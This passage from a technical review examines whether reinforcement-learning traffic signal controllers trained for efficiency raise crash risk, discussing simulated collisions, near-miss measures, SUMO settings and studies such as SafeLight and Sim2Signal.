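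Engineers sometimes run one left-turn arrow before the shared through green and the opposing arrow after it, because this can improve flow along a road with unevenly spaced signals. In the FHWA simulation, this change in phase order raised conflicts by 17 percent on a 50-second cycle and by 8 percent on a 105-second cycle. Simulated drivers have no habits to disrupt, so the increase must have come from the way the traffic streams met. The efficiency measure added conflicts in this simulation, but how real drivers react to an irregular learned signal is still inferred, not tested. Actuated signals skip phases every day, which suggests that skipping alone may not be very dangerous.

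Pedestrians are more likely to cross on red when they wait a long time. In *Distractions or long waits?*, Miladi, Waygood and colleagues (2025) observed people at 24 intersections in Montreal and Quebec City and found that waits under 30 seconds made risky crossing considerably less likely. A model from EMBARQ, a transport research group, also associated long waits and multiple signal phases with more crossing on red, according to Smart Cities Dive.

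Utah data complicate this. Singleton, Mekker and Boyer (2023), in *Pedestrian Traffic Signal Violations*, recorded 5,589 crossings at 39 signals. In 22 percent of them, people started on a steady "don't walk", and these people had tended to wait less than others. But crossing on red ends the wait, so violators will have short recorded waits whatever their reason for crossing. Miladi and colleagues treated waiting time as a feature of the intersection, which is a better way to test the effect of signal timing. Starting on red is also much more common than being in the path of moving traffic. Pedestrians spent at least five seconds in the crosswalk against a conflicting protected green in only 5 to 6 percent of the Utah crossings.

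A reward based only on vehicles gives the controller no reason to end a long green for a pedestrian. In light traffic, though, the short cycles that minimize vehicle delay also shorten pedestrians' waits. Frequent switching could therefore increase rear-end conflicts but reduce the number of pedestrians crossing on red at the same junction. Protecting left turns involves a similar trade-off because it may require longer cycles, according to PedBikeSafe, a guide to pedestrian safety measures. A designer therefore has to balance several kinds of crash and cannot choose the slower option every time.

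### When less delay also means less risk

If a learned controller lets more cars through without braking, it should prevent some rear-end crashes even without a safety term in its reward, because fewer drivers will have to stop and possibly be hit from behind.

Several findings suggest that cutting delay can also improve safety. In the FHWA simulation with a fixed 65-second cycle, raising traffic from 30 to 100 percent of capacity increased conflicts from 31 to 170 an hour. Conflicts rose by a factor of 5.5 while volume rose by a factor of 3.3, so congestion seems to add conflicts beyond those that come from having more cars. The National Academies recommend better coordination and less unnecessary delay to reduce red-light running, and they base their advice on the subject mainly on empirical data. FHWA also describes a Texas system that detects approaching trucks and adjusts the signal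 so that fewer are caught in the dilemma zone. It cut red-light running by heavy trucks by 80 percent, and in some cases it also reduced delay. That system worked on fast rural roads with quiet side streets, and FHWA did not expect the same results in cities.

Still, delay doesn't measure the number of stops. A queue-based reward treats a driver who stops twice for 10 seconds the same as one who stops once for 20, even though the drivers behind the first have to react in time twice. FHWA raised this possibility for adaptive systems in general, asking whether a network with many short stops is less safe than one with fewer stops and more delay.

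Its three-signal road offers a rough comparison. With a 50-second cycle, delay averaged 25 seconds per vehicle and there were 430 conflicts an hour. With a 105-second cycle, delay averaged 50 seconds and there were 340 conflicts an hour. The second case had more traffic, which accounts for some of the extra delay and makes the drop in conflicts more striking. A controller scored on delay would choose the shorter cycle wherever traffic allowed.

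### Why so few crashes reach the training data

Designers can address this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a crash occurs. But Du and colleagues point out that signals rarely cause crashes during training, so a controller needs a great deal of experience to learn from them.

The Louisiana records allow a rough estimate. Thapa and colleagues counted 13,278 crashes at 151 intersections over five years, or 17.6 per intersection per year. Half of these intersections handled between 10,000 and 20,000 vehicles a day. Taking 15,000 as typical gives 3.2 crashes per million vehicles. If a simulator reproduced that rate with 1,500 vehicles an hour, crashes would occur about this often:

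| Kind of crash | Share of all crashes | Simulated hours per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 210 |
| Any with injury or death | 26.5% | 780 |
| Left-turn | 9.6% | 2,200 |
| Death or severe injury | 0.5% | 38,000 |

A safer junction, with 5 crashes a year and 20,000 vehicles a day, has about 0.7 crashes per million vehicles, or one in roughly 970 simulated hours. A training run of 1,000 episodes of 1,000 seconds each lasts 278 hours. At the Louisiana rate, that run would contain one or two crashes, probably with no injuries and quite possibly unrelated to the signal.

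Crashes are rare, but they can cost about two-thirds as much as everyday delay. As an illustration, suppose a fatal crash costs $12 million, a severe injury crash $1 million, a moderate one $250,000, a minor one $100,000, and a crash with only property damage $10,000. With Louisiana's mix of severities, the average crash costs about $56,000. Spread over every vehicle that uses the intersection, crashes cost 18 cents per vehicle. If each vehicle loses 50 seconds and an hour of delay costs $20, delay costs 28 cents per vehicle.

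On these assumptions, a controller that saved every vehicle five seconds would gain 2.8 cents per vehicle, and a 15 percent rise in crashes would cancel the gain. At the safer junction, crashes would have to rise by about 70 percent to cancel it. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed prices, but ordinary timing decisions can change FHWA's conflict counts by well over 15 percent.

During an hour with 1,500 vehicles, delay costs about $420 and the expected cost of crashes is $270. Delay appears in every training episode, but the crash cost is zero in more than 99 percent of hours and very large in the rest. Suppose one policy causes 10 percent more crashes than another. Each policy would have to be simulated for some 174,000 hours, or 20 years of continuous traffic, for the gap to be twice its standard error. The safer policy would have about 840 crashes in that time. A few hours might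 be enough to detect a 10 percent difference in delay.

Crashes also cause delay, so in a realistic simulator an efficiency reward would reflect a small part of their cost. If a blocked lane delayed 750 vehicles by two minutes each, the total delay would be 25 vehicle-hours, worth $500, which is less than 1 percent of the average cost of a crash.

Because crashes are rare, researchers can count near misses instead, forbid dangerous actions, or use a learning method that copes better with rare events. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* takes the last approach, using a method meant to be more sensitive to rare, high-risk events such as collisions. Its learning agents are vehicles instead of signals.

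### What several agents add

In a network, one signal may create a danger that leads to a crash at another. The first two signals on FHWA's simulated road were 1,320 feet apart, which takes 20 seconds to drive at 45 mph. If the upstream signal releases a platoon 20 seconds before the downstream green ends, the platoon arrives just as the light turns yellow. By then, an upstream agent with a local reward has already been rewarded for clearing its queue. A reward that includes the queues on outgoing roads, like the one in *CoordLight*, would count the cars that stopped but not how hard they braked.

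FHWA's tests of the middle signal come closest to measuring this effect. The researchers expected any shift from the optimized timing to make more cars stop and so increase conflicts. On the 50-second cycle, a shift of +30 percent increased conflicts by 11 percent, but a shift of −10 percent reduced them by 5 percent and a shift of −30 percent made no difference. Poor coordination can evidently add conflicts, though the effect was modest compared with that of left-turn phasing. The optimized timing also doesn't necessarily seem to be the one with the fewest conflicts.

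A signal's effect on crash risk is harder to trace when neighboring signals keep adapting to each other. If a downstream signal has learned to hold its green for platoons, the upstream signal can release cars at almost any moment without much danger. If the downstream signal later learns to end that green early, the same release sends drivers into a yellow, even though the upstream signal hasn't changed. A safety test of one signal might therefore no longer be valid after its neighbors have trained further.

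A shared reward makes it hard to assign responsibility, and the rarity of crashes makes that problem worse. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* adds up the speed and queue scores of nine intersections to get one team reward, $r_t$. Training then adjusts the shared policy to increase

$$J = \frac{1}{|B|\,|I|}\sum_{B}\sum_{i \in I} r_t \,\log \pi(a_t^i \mid o_t^i)$$

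where *B* is a batch of recorded experience, *I* is the set of nine signals, and $\pi(a_t^i \mid o_t^i)$ is the probability that signal *i* takes action $a_t^i$ given its observation $o_t^i$. The same $r_t$ multiplies the term for every signal. If a designer added a crash penalty to it, one crash would count against the actions of all nine signals at that moment, including eight that probably had nothing to do with it.

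Delay changes every second, so it provides enough data for these false attributions to cancel out, but crashes are too rare. At the Louisiana rate, and with 1,500 vehicles an hour at each junction, nine junctions would have a crash every 23 simulated hours, compared with every 210 for one junction. Each signal acts once a second, so there would still be only about one crash for every 750,000 actions. Penalizing only the agent at the junction where a crash happened would make the training feedback clearer, but it would not penalize an upstream agent that sent the platoon at the wrong time. This reasoning is inferred from the training formula. An experiment could test it by adding the same near-miss penalty first to local rewards and then to a shared one.

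The nine signals all ran the same policy, which was first trained on a single, evenly balanced traffic pattern. Further training on difficult patterns shortened queues by up to 51 percent in the worst cases, so the original policy had left a lot of room for improvement at all nine junctions. That result concerns queues, but a shared policy that tended to end greens while cars were in the decision zone would also do so at every junction.

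Such a habit would at least be easier to detect. If it raised crashes by 10 percent at one Louisiana intersection, it would add about two a year, well within the normal variation of about four around an average of 17.6. Across 100 similar intersections, it would add 176 a year, against a normal variation of about 42. A city that installed one policy everywhere could expect to see the increase within a year, but only after those crashes had happened.

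## Simulations that count collisions

A simulator could expose a dangerous policy before any city installs it, but only if the simulated drivers can crash. Drivers in standard simulators rarely crash, so researchers who want to count collisions usually make the drivers worse on purpose. The number of collisions then depends on how much worse the drivers are made.

### Why simulated cars seldom crash

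SUMO sets each car's speed with a car-following model, a formula based on the gap to the car in front and the speeds of both. SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*, part of the program's documentation, gives the aim of the default model as driving as fast as possible "while maintaining perfect safety". A driver must always be able to avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes. In simplified form, the follower's speed *v* has to satisfy

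$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le g + \frac{v_l^2}{2b}$$

where *g* is the gap, $v_l$ the leader's speed, *b* the braking rate of both cars and τ the time headway the driver keeps, one second by default. The left side is the distance the follower needs to stop. The right side is the gap plus the distance the leader covers while stopping. With a braking rate of 4.5 metres per second squared, two cars both doing 50 km/h need a gap of about 14 metres. If the leader is standing still 20 metres ahead, the follower can be doing at most 35 km/h.

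Simulated drivers always obey this limit, so they have room to brake. Ending a green at a bad moment therefore does not normally cause a rear-end crash in the simulation.

The default drivers also stop at red lights. *A Traffic Prediction-Based Individualized Driver Warning System to Reduce Red Light Violations* (2024) had to change SUMO's driver model before its test car would run a red light. *A Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of the Impact of the V2X Channel* (2020), a study of collision warnings sent by radio, says that drivers in SUMO's basic operation are careful and respect the right of way, so there are no collisions "by design". Its simulated crashes come from drivers who ignore the right of way.

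Short yellows are less of a problem in simulation than on a real road. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that trains signals in one simulator and tests them in another, sets the normal braking rate at 4.5 metres per second squared. At that rate, FHWA's yellow formula makes 3 seconds long enough up to about 40 mph, compared with 27 mph at the gentler rate normally used in the formula. A controller could therefore show a 3-second yellow on a 35 mph road without catching any simulated driver in the dilemma zone.

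Al Rafi and colleagues report that when two cars get in each other's way inside a junction, SUMO resolves the conflict with an emergency stop, so they give collisions zero weight in their safety score. They can compute near misses in SUMO but not in CityFlow, the simulator used in *CoordLight* and *HALight*. Testing those two controllers for crash risk would probably require moving them to another simulator.

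SUMO doesn't prevent every collision. In *Slower but Faster*, Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing (2026) simulated networks of 16 junctions with the default driving models and recorded up to 36.6 collisions per four-hour run but no emergency stops, almost the reverse of what Al Rafi and colleagues describe. Some of these collisions may be faults in the simulation. On SUMO's user mailing list, the developer Jakob (2019) warned in *Inquiry : Disabling vehicle crashes and accidents* that many unplanned collisions suggest a problem with the road network, the traffic lights or the vehicle settings. In a later thread, *Safety*, Jakob (2021) explained that SUMO detects junction collisions from overlapping vehicle shapes, so a misplaced waiting position inside a junction can register as a crash.

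### Settings that make crashes possible

SUMO's documentation lists many ways to make driving less safe. These are the ones most relevant to signals:

| SUMO setting | Default | Effect when changed |
|---|---|---|
| jmDriveAfterRedTime | Off | Drivers run a light that turned red less than this many seconds ago |
| jmIgnoreFoeProb | 0 | Drivers sometimes ignore traffic that has the right of way, if it is moving slowly enough |
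| jmIgnoreJunctionFoeProb | 0 | Drivers sometimes ignore vehicles and pedestrians already in the junction |
| jmTimegapMinor | 1 second | Below 1, drivers pass closer to traffic that has priority |
| tau | 1 second | Below the length of a simulation step, drivers follow too closely to react |
| apparentDecel | Actual braking rate | If lower, other drivers misjudge how hard a car can brake |

Changing jmDriveAfterRedTime would address a weakness in studies like Alsaqabi's, which assume that every driver obeys the signal. Some vehicles would then enter after the light turns red, so the simulation could test how well a clearance interval prevents angle crashes.

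The probabilities are hard to interpret because SUMO makes a new random draw at every simulation step. If the chance of ignoring a car in the junction is 0.1 and the car is in the way for three seconds, a driver simulated in one-second steps ignores it at least once in 27 percent of cases (1 − 0.9³). With steps of a tenth of a second, this rises to 96 percent (1 − 0.9³⁰). Ignoring a car for a tenth of a second doesn't necessarily cause a crash, but two studies that use the same probability with different step lengths could get very different collision counts.

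Counts also depend on which collisions the researcher sets SUMO to record. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, the program by default registers a collision whenever the gap between two cars on the same road falls below a minimum, usually 2.5 metres, even if they never touch. It checks for collisions between vehicles inside a junction only if the user turns on that option. A study could therefore report no angle or left-turn crashes only because the researcher left that option off.

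After a collision, SUMO by default moves the following vehicle to the next road on its route. The crash doesn't block the junction, and the vehicle that was moved gets through sooner than it otherwise might have. A crash therefore adds nothing to the delay measured by an efficiency reward unless the researcher also sets SUMO to hold the vehicles in place for a while.

### The SafeLight experiment

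Du and colleagues ran an early direct test of whether signals trained for efficiency have more collisions. They raised the probability that drivers ignore conflicting vehicles already in the intersection, and called this a stress test. The setting they changed matches the description of jmIgnoreJunctionFoeProb. They used two intersections, an artificial one with four approaches and a model of a real one in Cologne with real traffic flows. Both had permitted left turns and U-turns.

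Their efficiency-trained controller used 3DQN, a form of Q-learning, with a reward based on waiting time. They tested it with cyclic control at both intersections and with acyclic control in Cologne. It had more collisions than fixed-time control in all three settings.

Another test at the artificial intersection used acyclic control and a different learning method, independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO). IPPO is a multi-agent method in which each signal learns separately, but this test had only one signal. The figures are averages over ten runs, and the last three rows show versions of the controller with added safety rules.

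| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 27.38 | 7.0 |
| Efficiency-trained | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| With action correction | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| With an added loss term | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| With reward shaping | 16.60 | 0.0 |

The controller trained for efficiency had 61 percent less delay than fixed-time control but 3.5 times as many collisions (245 against 70 over ten runs). That difference is far too large to be due to chance if the collisions were roughly independent. More traffic is also an unlikely explanation, because both controllers ran the same junction with the same demand.

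Du and colleagues present the table as a test of IPPO, but they label the efficiency-trained row "3DQN". Either the label is a mistake or that controller used a different learning method from the three below it. The comparison with fixed-time control holds either way, but if the methods differed, some of the gap between the efficiency-trained controller and the safer versions could be due to the method instead of the safety rules.

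Fixed-time control is also a weak baseline, because many real signals are actuated. The experiment doesn't show how many collisions would have occurred under actuated control with the same reckless drivers.

### How the safety modules work

Every version of SafeLight uses the same safety model, a set of rules that classify signal actions as safe or unsafe based on current traffic. The rules come from the left-turn guidance in FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*. For example, one rule classifies a permitted left turn as unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic is above 45 mph. The versions differ in how they use the model's classification.

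**Action correction** is the simplest method. The safety model checks each phase the controller picks. If the phase includes a permitted left turn that the model flags as unsafe, the left-turn signal goes red and the rest of the phase runs as chosen. The controller still learns only to reduce waiting. Du and colleagues warn that frequent corrections could make training unstable, but the occasional corrections in their experiments did little harm to learning.

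**An added loss term** changes how the network learns. Training normally adjusts the network to reduce a loss, here the squared error in its Q-values. Du and colleagues add a second quantity, which measures how far the controller's preferences among phases are from those the safety model would want:

$$J = \lambda_1\,(\text{error in } Q)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here *q*(*a*) is the controller's current preference for phase *a*, *p*(*a*) is the safe preference, and the two λs set the balance between the aims. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the controller puts 70 percent of its preference on a phase with a permitted left turn and 30 percent on one with a protected turn, while the safe preferences are 10 and 90 percent. The divergence is then 0.79, and it falls to 0.12 if training moves the controller's preferences to 30 and 70 percent. When the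 chosen action is already safe, the term is zero.

This version added the least delay. Compared with the efficiency-trained controller, it had 84 percent fewer collisions and 23 percent more delay, and it still beat fixed-time control on both measures. But nothing prevents it from choosing an unsafe phase after training, and someone has to tune the two λs for each intersection.

**Reward shaping** subtracts a multiple of the same divergence from the reward. Because the controller learns from the sum of later rewards, the penalty also counts against earlier decisions that led to the unsafe one. In the ten IPPO runs, reward shaping had no collisions and action correction had two in total. This difference is too small to rank them, since ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true average as high as 0.3 per run. On the artificial intersection with cyclic control and 3DQN, reward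 shaping reduced collisions by 99.3 percent, while action correction reduced them by 93.9 percent.

**Adding to the state** means giving the network the safety model's output as an extra input. This can't work alone, because the unchanged reward wouldn't train the controller to use the information, so Du and colleagues combined it with the loss term or with reward shaping. They saw no improvement over using either of those without the extra input.

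Action correction was designed to prevent every collision, so Du and colleagues watched replays to see why some remained. In one kind, a left-turning driver who entered on green collided with an oncoming driver who entered on yellow. In the other, a driver who entered on yellow was still in the intersection when the light turned red and collided with another vehicle. Rules about left-turn phases can't prevent either kind. A longer clearance interval might prevent the second, and Du and colleagues suggest yellow and red timing as future work.

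Reward shaping also avoided some collisions that action correction did not. The paper doesn't explain why. The penalty may have taught the controller to use permitted turns less often in general, which would leave fewer turning drivers in the intersection when the light changed.

Action correction only turns some left-turn signals red, yet it removed nearly all of the original 24.5 collisions, so most of them must have involved permitted left turns. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a controller trained only for efficiency can handle permitted turns badly when drivers are careless. The same controller might have had few collisions at an intersection where every left turn has its own arrow. The experiment provides almost no evidence about rear-end crashes, because the drivers were reckless only toward vehicles already in the intersection and otherwise kept the safe gaps described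 above.

Two earlier methods that weigh safety against delay had 0.8 and 7.3 collisions per run, and both caused more delay than any SafeLight version in the table. One worked well with cyclic control but did not reduce collisions with acyclic control. Du and colleagues found that acyclic control generally led to more collisions, which they give as one reason most real signals keep a regular cycle.

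### Collisions across a network

Du and colleagues tested one intersection at a time, so their results can't show whether one signal's timing causes a crash at the next. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Muyang Fan, covers 14 intersections in SUMO and uses collision rate as its main metric. It doesn't answer this question either, because its learning agents are robot vehicles, which decide whether to go or stop within 30 metres of intersections without signals. The network's signals run on fixed timings.

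Fan varied the number of signalized intersections and the share of robot vehicles. Each figure below is the percentage of the network's 7,897 vehicles that were in at least one collision.

| Robot vehicles | 2 signals | 4 signals | 6 signals | 8 signals | 10 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.48 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.15 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 3.39 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 1.27 | 2.48 |
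| 80% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.06 |

Networks with more signals tended to have more collisions, and Fan concludes that intersections controlled by robot vehicles are safer than conventional signals. But the rates cover the whole network, so they don't show which kind of intersection the collisions happened at. They are also very high, with a rate of 3.14 percent meaning that about 250 vehicles crashed in a run of less than 17 minutes. The reward formula, as printed, also has a sign error that gives a vehicle a bonus for colliding.

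The result most relevant to signals comes from a test in which Fan replaced every left turn with a straight movement. In the network with 10 signals, the collision rate fell at every share of robot vehicles, for example from 2.48 to 0.93 percent at a share of 60 percent. In the network with 4 signals, it rose in all four cases. Removing left turns is a much larger change than any signal controller could make, so these results are weak evidence for how a learned signal should handle left turns.

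Nuthakki (2025), in *Safety Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning Enabled, Traffic Flow Optimization In 3D City-Wide Simulation*, trained one central controller for a network of 46 traffic lights and counted collisions. The simulation uses Unity, a video game engine, and models cars as physical objects that can collide. The controller sets the length of every green and can also change speed limits. Its reward subtracts 1 for a serious collision and 0.01 for any collision between vehicles, and adds small amounts for traffic flow. Compared with the baseline, serious collisions fell from 424 to 106 and other collisions between vehicles from 5,082 to 1,046, while the average distance each car travelled more than quadrupled.

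These counts are a poor guide to real crashes. A simulated car detects obstacles only 6 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 0.3 seconds or less at the speed limits used, so it often has no chance to stop. A collision counts as serious if the car then stays stuck for more than 30 seconds, so better traffic flow could lower the number of serious collisions even if the impacts were no milder. Collisions with kerbs and other objects fell the most, by 96 percent. A signal has little direct influence on whether a driver hits a kerb, so much of the improvement may come from less crowding.

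Nuthakki also didn't train a controller for efficiency alone, so the experiment can't show whether such a controller would have had more or fewer collisions than the baseline. A multi-agent version earned lower rewards than the central controller in early trials, and Nuthakki left it out of the main tests.

Dailisan and colleagues compared several kinds of signal control on the same networks. None was learned, but two share features with learned controllers. Analytic+ can switch from any phase to any other, choosing the traffic it can serve most efficiently. AcoLight holds a green until its lanes are empty or blocked or 90 seconds have passed, then usually moves to the next phase in the cycle that has cars waiting. Both use only local measurements, as many MARL signals do.

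On a regular grid, signals with a fixed order of phases had no collisions, while Analytic+ had 2.7 per run at the highest steady demand and 4.9 when demand also surged. This fits what Du and colleagues found about acyclic control. Dailisan and colleagues describe a likely mechanism. The fixed plans always follow a permitted left turn with a protected one, which lets waiting drivers clear the junction. Analytic+ can skip the protected turn, so the researchers gave it a 2-second all-red interval after a permitted turn. A longer interval would reduce collisions further but add delay.

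An irregular network with the same number of junctions gave a very different ranking. At the highest demand with the largest surges, actuated control had 36.6 collisions per run, Analytic+ had 11.1 and AcoLight had at most 0.3. Analytic+ and AcoLight also had less delay there than actuated control. Collisions generally rose with demand, so a controller that kept traffic moving seems to have prevented some of them. A controller trained for efficiency might get the same benefit in heavy traffic, even if its free choice of phases adds some risk.

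The absolute collision counts are unrealistically high. Under actuated control, the irregular network had about 2 collisions per 1,000 completed trips. Even if every trip passed through ten junctions, that would be more than 60 times the crash rate in the Louisiana records. Dailisan and colleagues use the counts only to compare types of control.

AcoLight's near-zero count suggests that the timing of phase changes matters more than how freely a signal responds to traffic. AcoLight usually waits for its lanes to empty, so few drivers are probably near the stop line or inside the junction when the light changes. The study doesn't record where vehicles were at each change, so this explanation is an inference. Adding a learned controller to the comparison would be fairly easy because the regular grid comes from RESCO, the benchmark *CROSS* also uses.

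## Simulations that count near misses

Simulated drivers seldom crash, but they often come close enough for researchers to count near misses without making the drivers reckless. About an hour of simulated traffic is enough to produce hundreds. By this measure, signals trained for efficiency look safer than fixed-time control, whereas Du and colleagues found the opposite when they counted collisions. Whether these results conflict depends on what counts as a near miss in the simulations.

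### From vehicle paths to a count

*Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), TechBrief* (Gettman and Shelby, 2008) defines a conflict as a situation in which two road users will probably collide unless one takes evasive action. To find conflicts in a simulation, software calculates the time to collision (TTC) for each pair of vehicles at each time step and logs the encounter if the TTC is below a threshold.

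The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) built its Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM) to count near misses in traffic simulations. The agency's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) points out that crash records can't assess a new control strategy before someone installs it. SSAM uses time to collision (TTC) for rear-end conflicts and post-encroachment time for crossing conflicts, according to *PRISA* (2026), which presents a roadside laser system for assessing intersections.

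SUMO has a built-in alternative to SSAM, the SSM device. Users set the thresholds that determine which encounters count as conflicts, according to *SSM Device*, a page of Eclipse SUMO's documentation. The two tools can disagree even with the same thresholds. In *Questions about SSM device*, a thread on SUMO's mailing list, a user reported 600 conflicts from SSAM but 800 from SUMO for the same simulation. The reply explained that small differences in computation can change such counts a lot. The tools also sort conflicts differently, SSAM by the angle between the vehicles and SUMO by the layout of the road. Counts from one tool are therefore a poor benchmark for counts from the other.

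### The 1.5-second threshold

Studies of signals commonly follow the convention of counting a near miss when time to collision (TTC) falls to 1.5 seconds. Al Rafi and colleagues take this threshold from a 2017 review of near-miss measures. The default in Eclipse SUMO is 3 seconds, though 1.5 appears in a comment in its source code.

Some arithmetic shows why 1.5 seconds is a reasonable place to draw the line. Suppose a driver is closing on the car ahead at a speed Δ*v*, takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes, while the car ahead keeps its speed. The braking rate needed to avoid contact is

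$$b = \frac{\Delta v}{2(\text{TTC} - t)}$$

At a closing speed of 5 metres per second (18 km/h), a driver who takes one second to react can avoid a collision at a TTC of 3 seconds by braking gently, at 1.25 metres per second squared. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, the driver must brake at 5 metres per second squared, slightly harder than the 4.5 that SUMO's drivers normally use. At 1 second, the driver has no time left to brake. Longer thresholds also require predicting further ahead, and Islam and Das cite a 2024 study in which TTC performed worse beyond about two seconds.

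However, a single threshold ignores speed. A driver doing 45 mph behind a car doing 15 mph, with a TTC of 2 seconds, has to brake at 6.7 metres per second squared but isn't counted. A driver who approaches a queue at walking pace with a TTC of 1.4 seconds is counted, despite needing to brake at less than 2 metres per second squared.

Ordinary stops can count as well. A driver braking steadily at rate *b* to stop just behind a standing car is *v*²/2*b* away from it, so

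$$\text{TTC} = \frac{v^2/2b}{v} = \frac{v}{2b}$$

When a driver brakes steadily at 4.5 metres per second squared to stop right behind a stationary car, the time to collision is below the 1.5-second threshold at any speed under 49 km/h, even though the driver is fully in control. On city streets, a count of near misses may therefore partly be a count of cars stopping behind other cars. The number of these stops that the software logs also depends, among other things, on the length of the time step and how the software measures the gap between the cars.

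Lowering the threshold can reduce the number of near misses counted even if safety hasn't changed. In *Exploring the Impact of Traffic Signal Control and Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Karbasi, Yang and Razavi (2024) used a threshold of 1.5 seconds for human drivers and 0.5 seconds for automated cars. Under a fixed signal plan, near misses fell from 2,835 with only human drivers to 98 with only automated cars. Karbasi and colleagues attribute the fall to the automated cars, but the lower threshold for those cars excluded every encounter between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, which may explain much of the fall.

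### Checks against real streets

An earlier plan from the U.S. Department of Transportation listed hypotheses that a validation of simulated near misses would have to support. The first, which had to hold before researchers tested any other, was that they could use near-miss measures to distinguish a safer design or strategy from a less safe one. Another was that simulations produce many near misses where observers on the street also count many.

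*PRISA* reports that later studies found a significant correlation between simulated near misses and crash records at signalized intersections. This is encouraging, but busy intersections tend to have more crashes and more near misses, so a tool that did little more than count cars would also show a correlation. To help choose between two controllers, a simulation must show fewer near misses for the one that would cause fewer crashes under the same traffic.

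Simulated near-miss counts have shown large errors when compared with video. Essa (2021), in *Real-time Safety and Mobility Optimization of Traffic Signals in a Connected-vehicle Environment*, compared simulated rear-end near misses with those in 54 hours of footage from six approaches. The counts from VISSIM and SSAM were off by 86.5 percent on average. After calibration, which adjusts the simulation to match local conditions, they were still off by 54.7 percent.

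Essa then used the same simulator but estimated near misses from traffic volume, queue build-up and the timing of arrivals, using equations fitted to filmed near misses, rather than scanning pairs of vehicles. The average error fell to 28.9 percent before calibration and 19.1 percent after. VISSIM seems to have reproduced traffic flow much better than the movements of individual drivers. The comparison somewhat favors Essa's own method, because his equations, unlike SSAM's rules, came from observed near misses.

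Video is an imperfect standard too. In *AgenticConflictLens*, Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues (2026) report that automatic systems can mistake tracking errors, or road users who are merely near each other, for conflicts. On 96 hours of annotated footage, their system reached F1 scores of 0.84 in Bellevue and 0.80 in New York, the best result among the methods they compared. F1 combines the share of flagged events that are real with the share of real events that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

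Success in simulating one type of near miss also doesn't carry over to the others. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) concludes that near-miss measures need validation for each traffic condition, road layout and type of conflict. Essa's work covers rear-end conflicts, so it doesn't support the use of simulated left-turn conflicts, where drivers' misjudgements matter most. As an alternative, *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) proposes simulating those misjudgements explicitly. Another option is to use a statistical model to estimate crashes from the most extreme near misses.

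### One intersection in light traffic

Karbasi and colleagues wanted to know whether a signal trained only to reduce waiting would also reduce near misses. They simulated one intersection in SUMO, with four lanes on each approach and a 50 km/h speed limit. The controller could choose among four phases in any order. Two served only left turns, so every left turn was protected. Each green lasted at least 10 seconds and could be extended 10 seconds at a time, and each change of phase included a 4-second yellow.

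They compared it with SUMO's default 90-second fixed plan, using 1,200 vehicles over 1.5 hours. These are the results with only human drivers:

| Type of near miss | Fixed plan | Learned controller | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 2,582 | 592 | −77% |
| Crossing | 253 | 225 | −11% |
| Total | 2,835 | 817 | −71% |

The paper rounds the fall in rear-end near misses up to 80 percent. In further runs where automated cars made up 20 and 40 percent of traffic, the learned controller again had 77 percent fewer rear-end near misses than the fixed plan. The fall of 28 in crossing near misses could be due to chance, since it is only about 1.3 standard errors if the events are independent. But crossing near misses also fell by 15 and 18 percent in the runs with automated cars, so there may be a modest real effect.

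The baseline was very weak. The simulation spread 1,200 vehicles over 16 incoming lanes and 1.5 hours, an average of 50 per lane per hour, or one every 72 seconds. On a 90-second cycle, many drivers would have waited at a red light while nobody used the green. Almost any signal that responds to traffic, including ordinary actuated control, would stop fewer cars. Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one level of demand and did not compare delays with those under Webster's method, a standard way of setting a fixed plan.

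In light traffic, the controller trained to cut delay had far fewer rear-end near misses than a slow fixed plan, even though one might expect such a controller to be riskiest there. It might not have had far fewer than a well-timed fixed plan.

The counts are suspiciously high. The fixed plan produced 2.4 near misses per vehicle, even though most cars would have had few others to follow in their lanes. The software probably logged many harmless encounters and perhaps counted some more than once.

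It is also unclear what the crossing near misses were, since the learned controller never gave green to two crossing streams at once. Some of the 225 could have involved a car clearing the junction as the next phase began. Others may be false alarms, in which a car slowing for a red light appears to be heading into cross traffic. The paper also doesn't say how the fixed plan handled left turns. Its crossing counts are therefore very weak evidence about the danger of permitted turns.

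### Ten networks scored on near misses

Al Rafi and colleagues ran a wider test in September 2026 as part of their Sim2Signal benchmark. The test covers ten road networks in Tempe, Bullhead City, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou, with 1 to 16 signals each. Five have several signals, so it is closer to a test of MARL than any single-intersection study.

They trained two controllers in CityFlow, each with its usual reward. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, and the other was PressLight, which is based on pressure. They then ran both in SUMO and scored them on an objective that the controllers had never seen:

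$$R = -\left(0.5\,\phi_{\text{queue}} + 2.0\,\phi_{\text{near miss}}\right)$$

Each φ is a cost divided by a fixed amount to put it on a common scale. A score closer to zero is better.

DQN and PressLight both beat fixed-time control on all ten networks. On the 16-signal Tempe network, DQN scored −3.16 and PressLight −4.07, while fixed-time control scored −8.92. DQN beat max-pressure control on seven networks, and PressLight beat it on six. The benchmark does not include actuated control.

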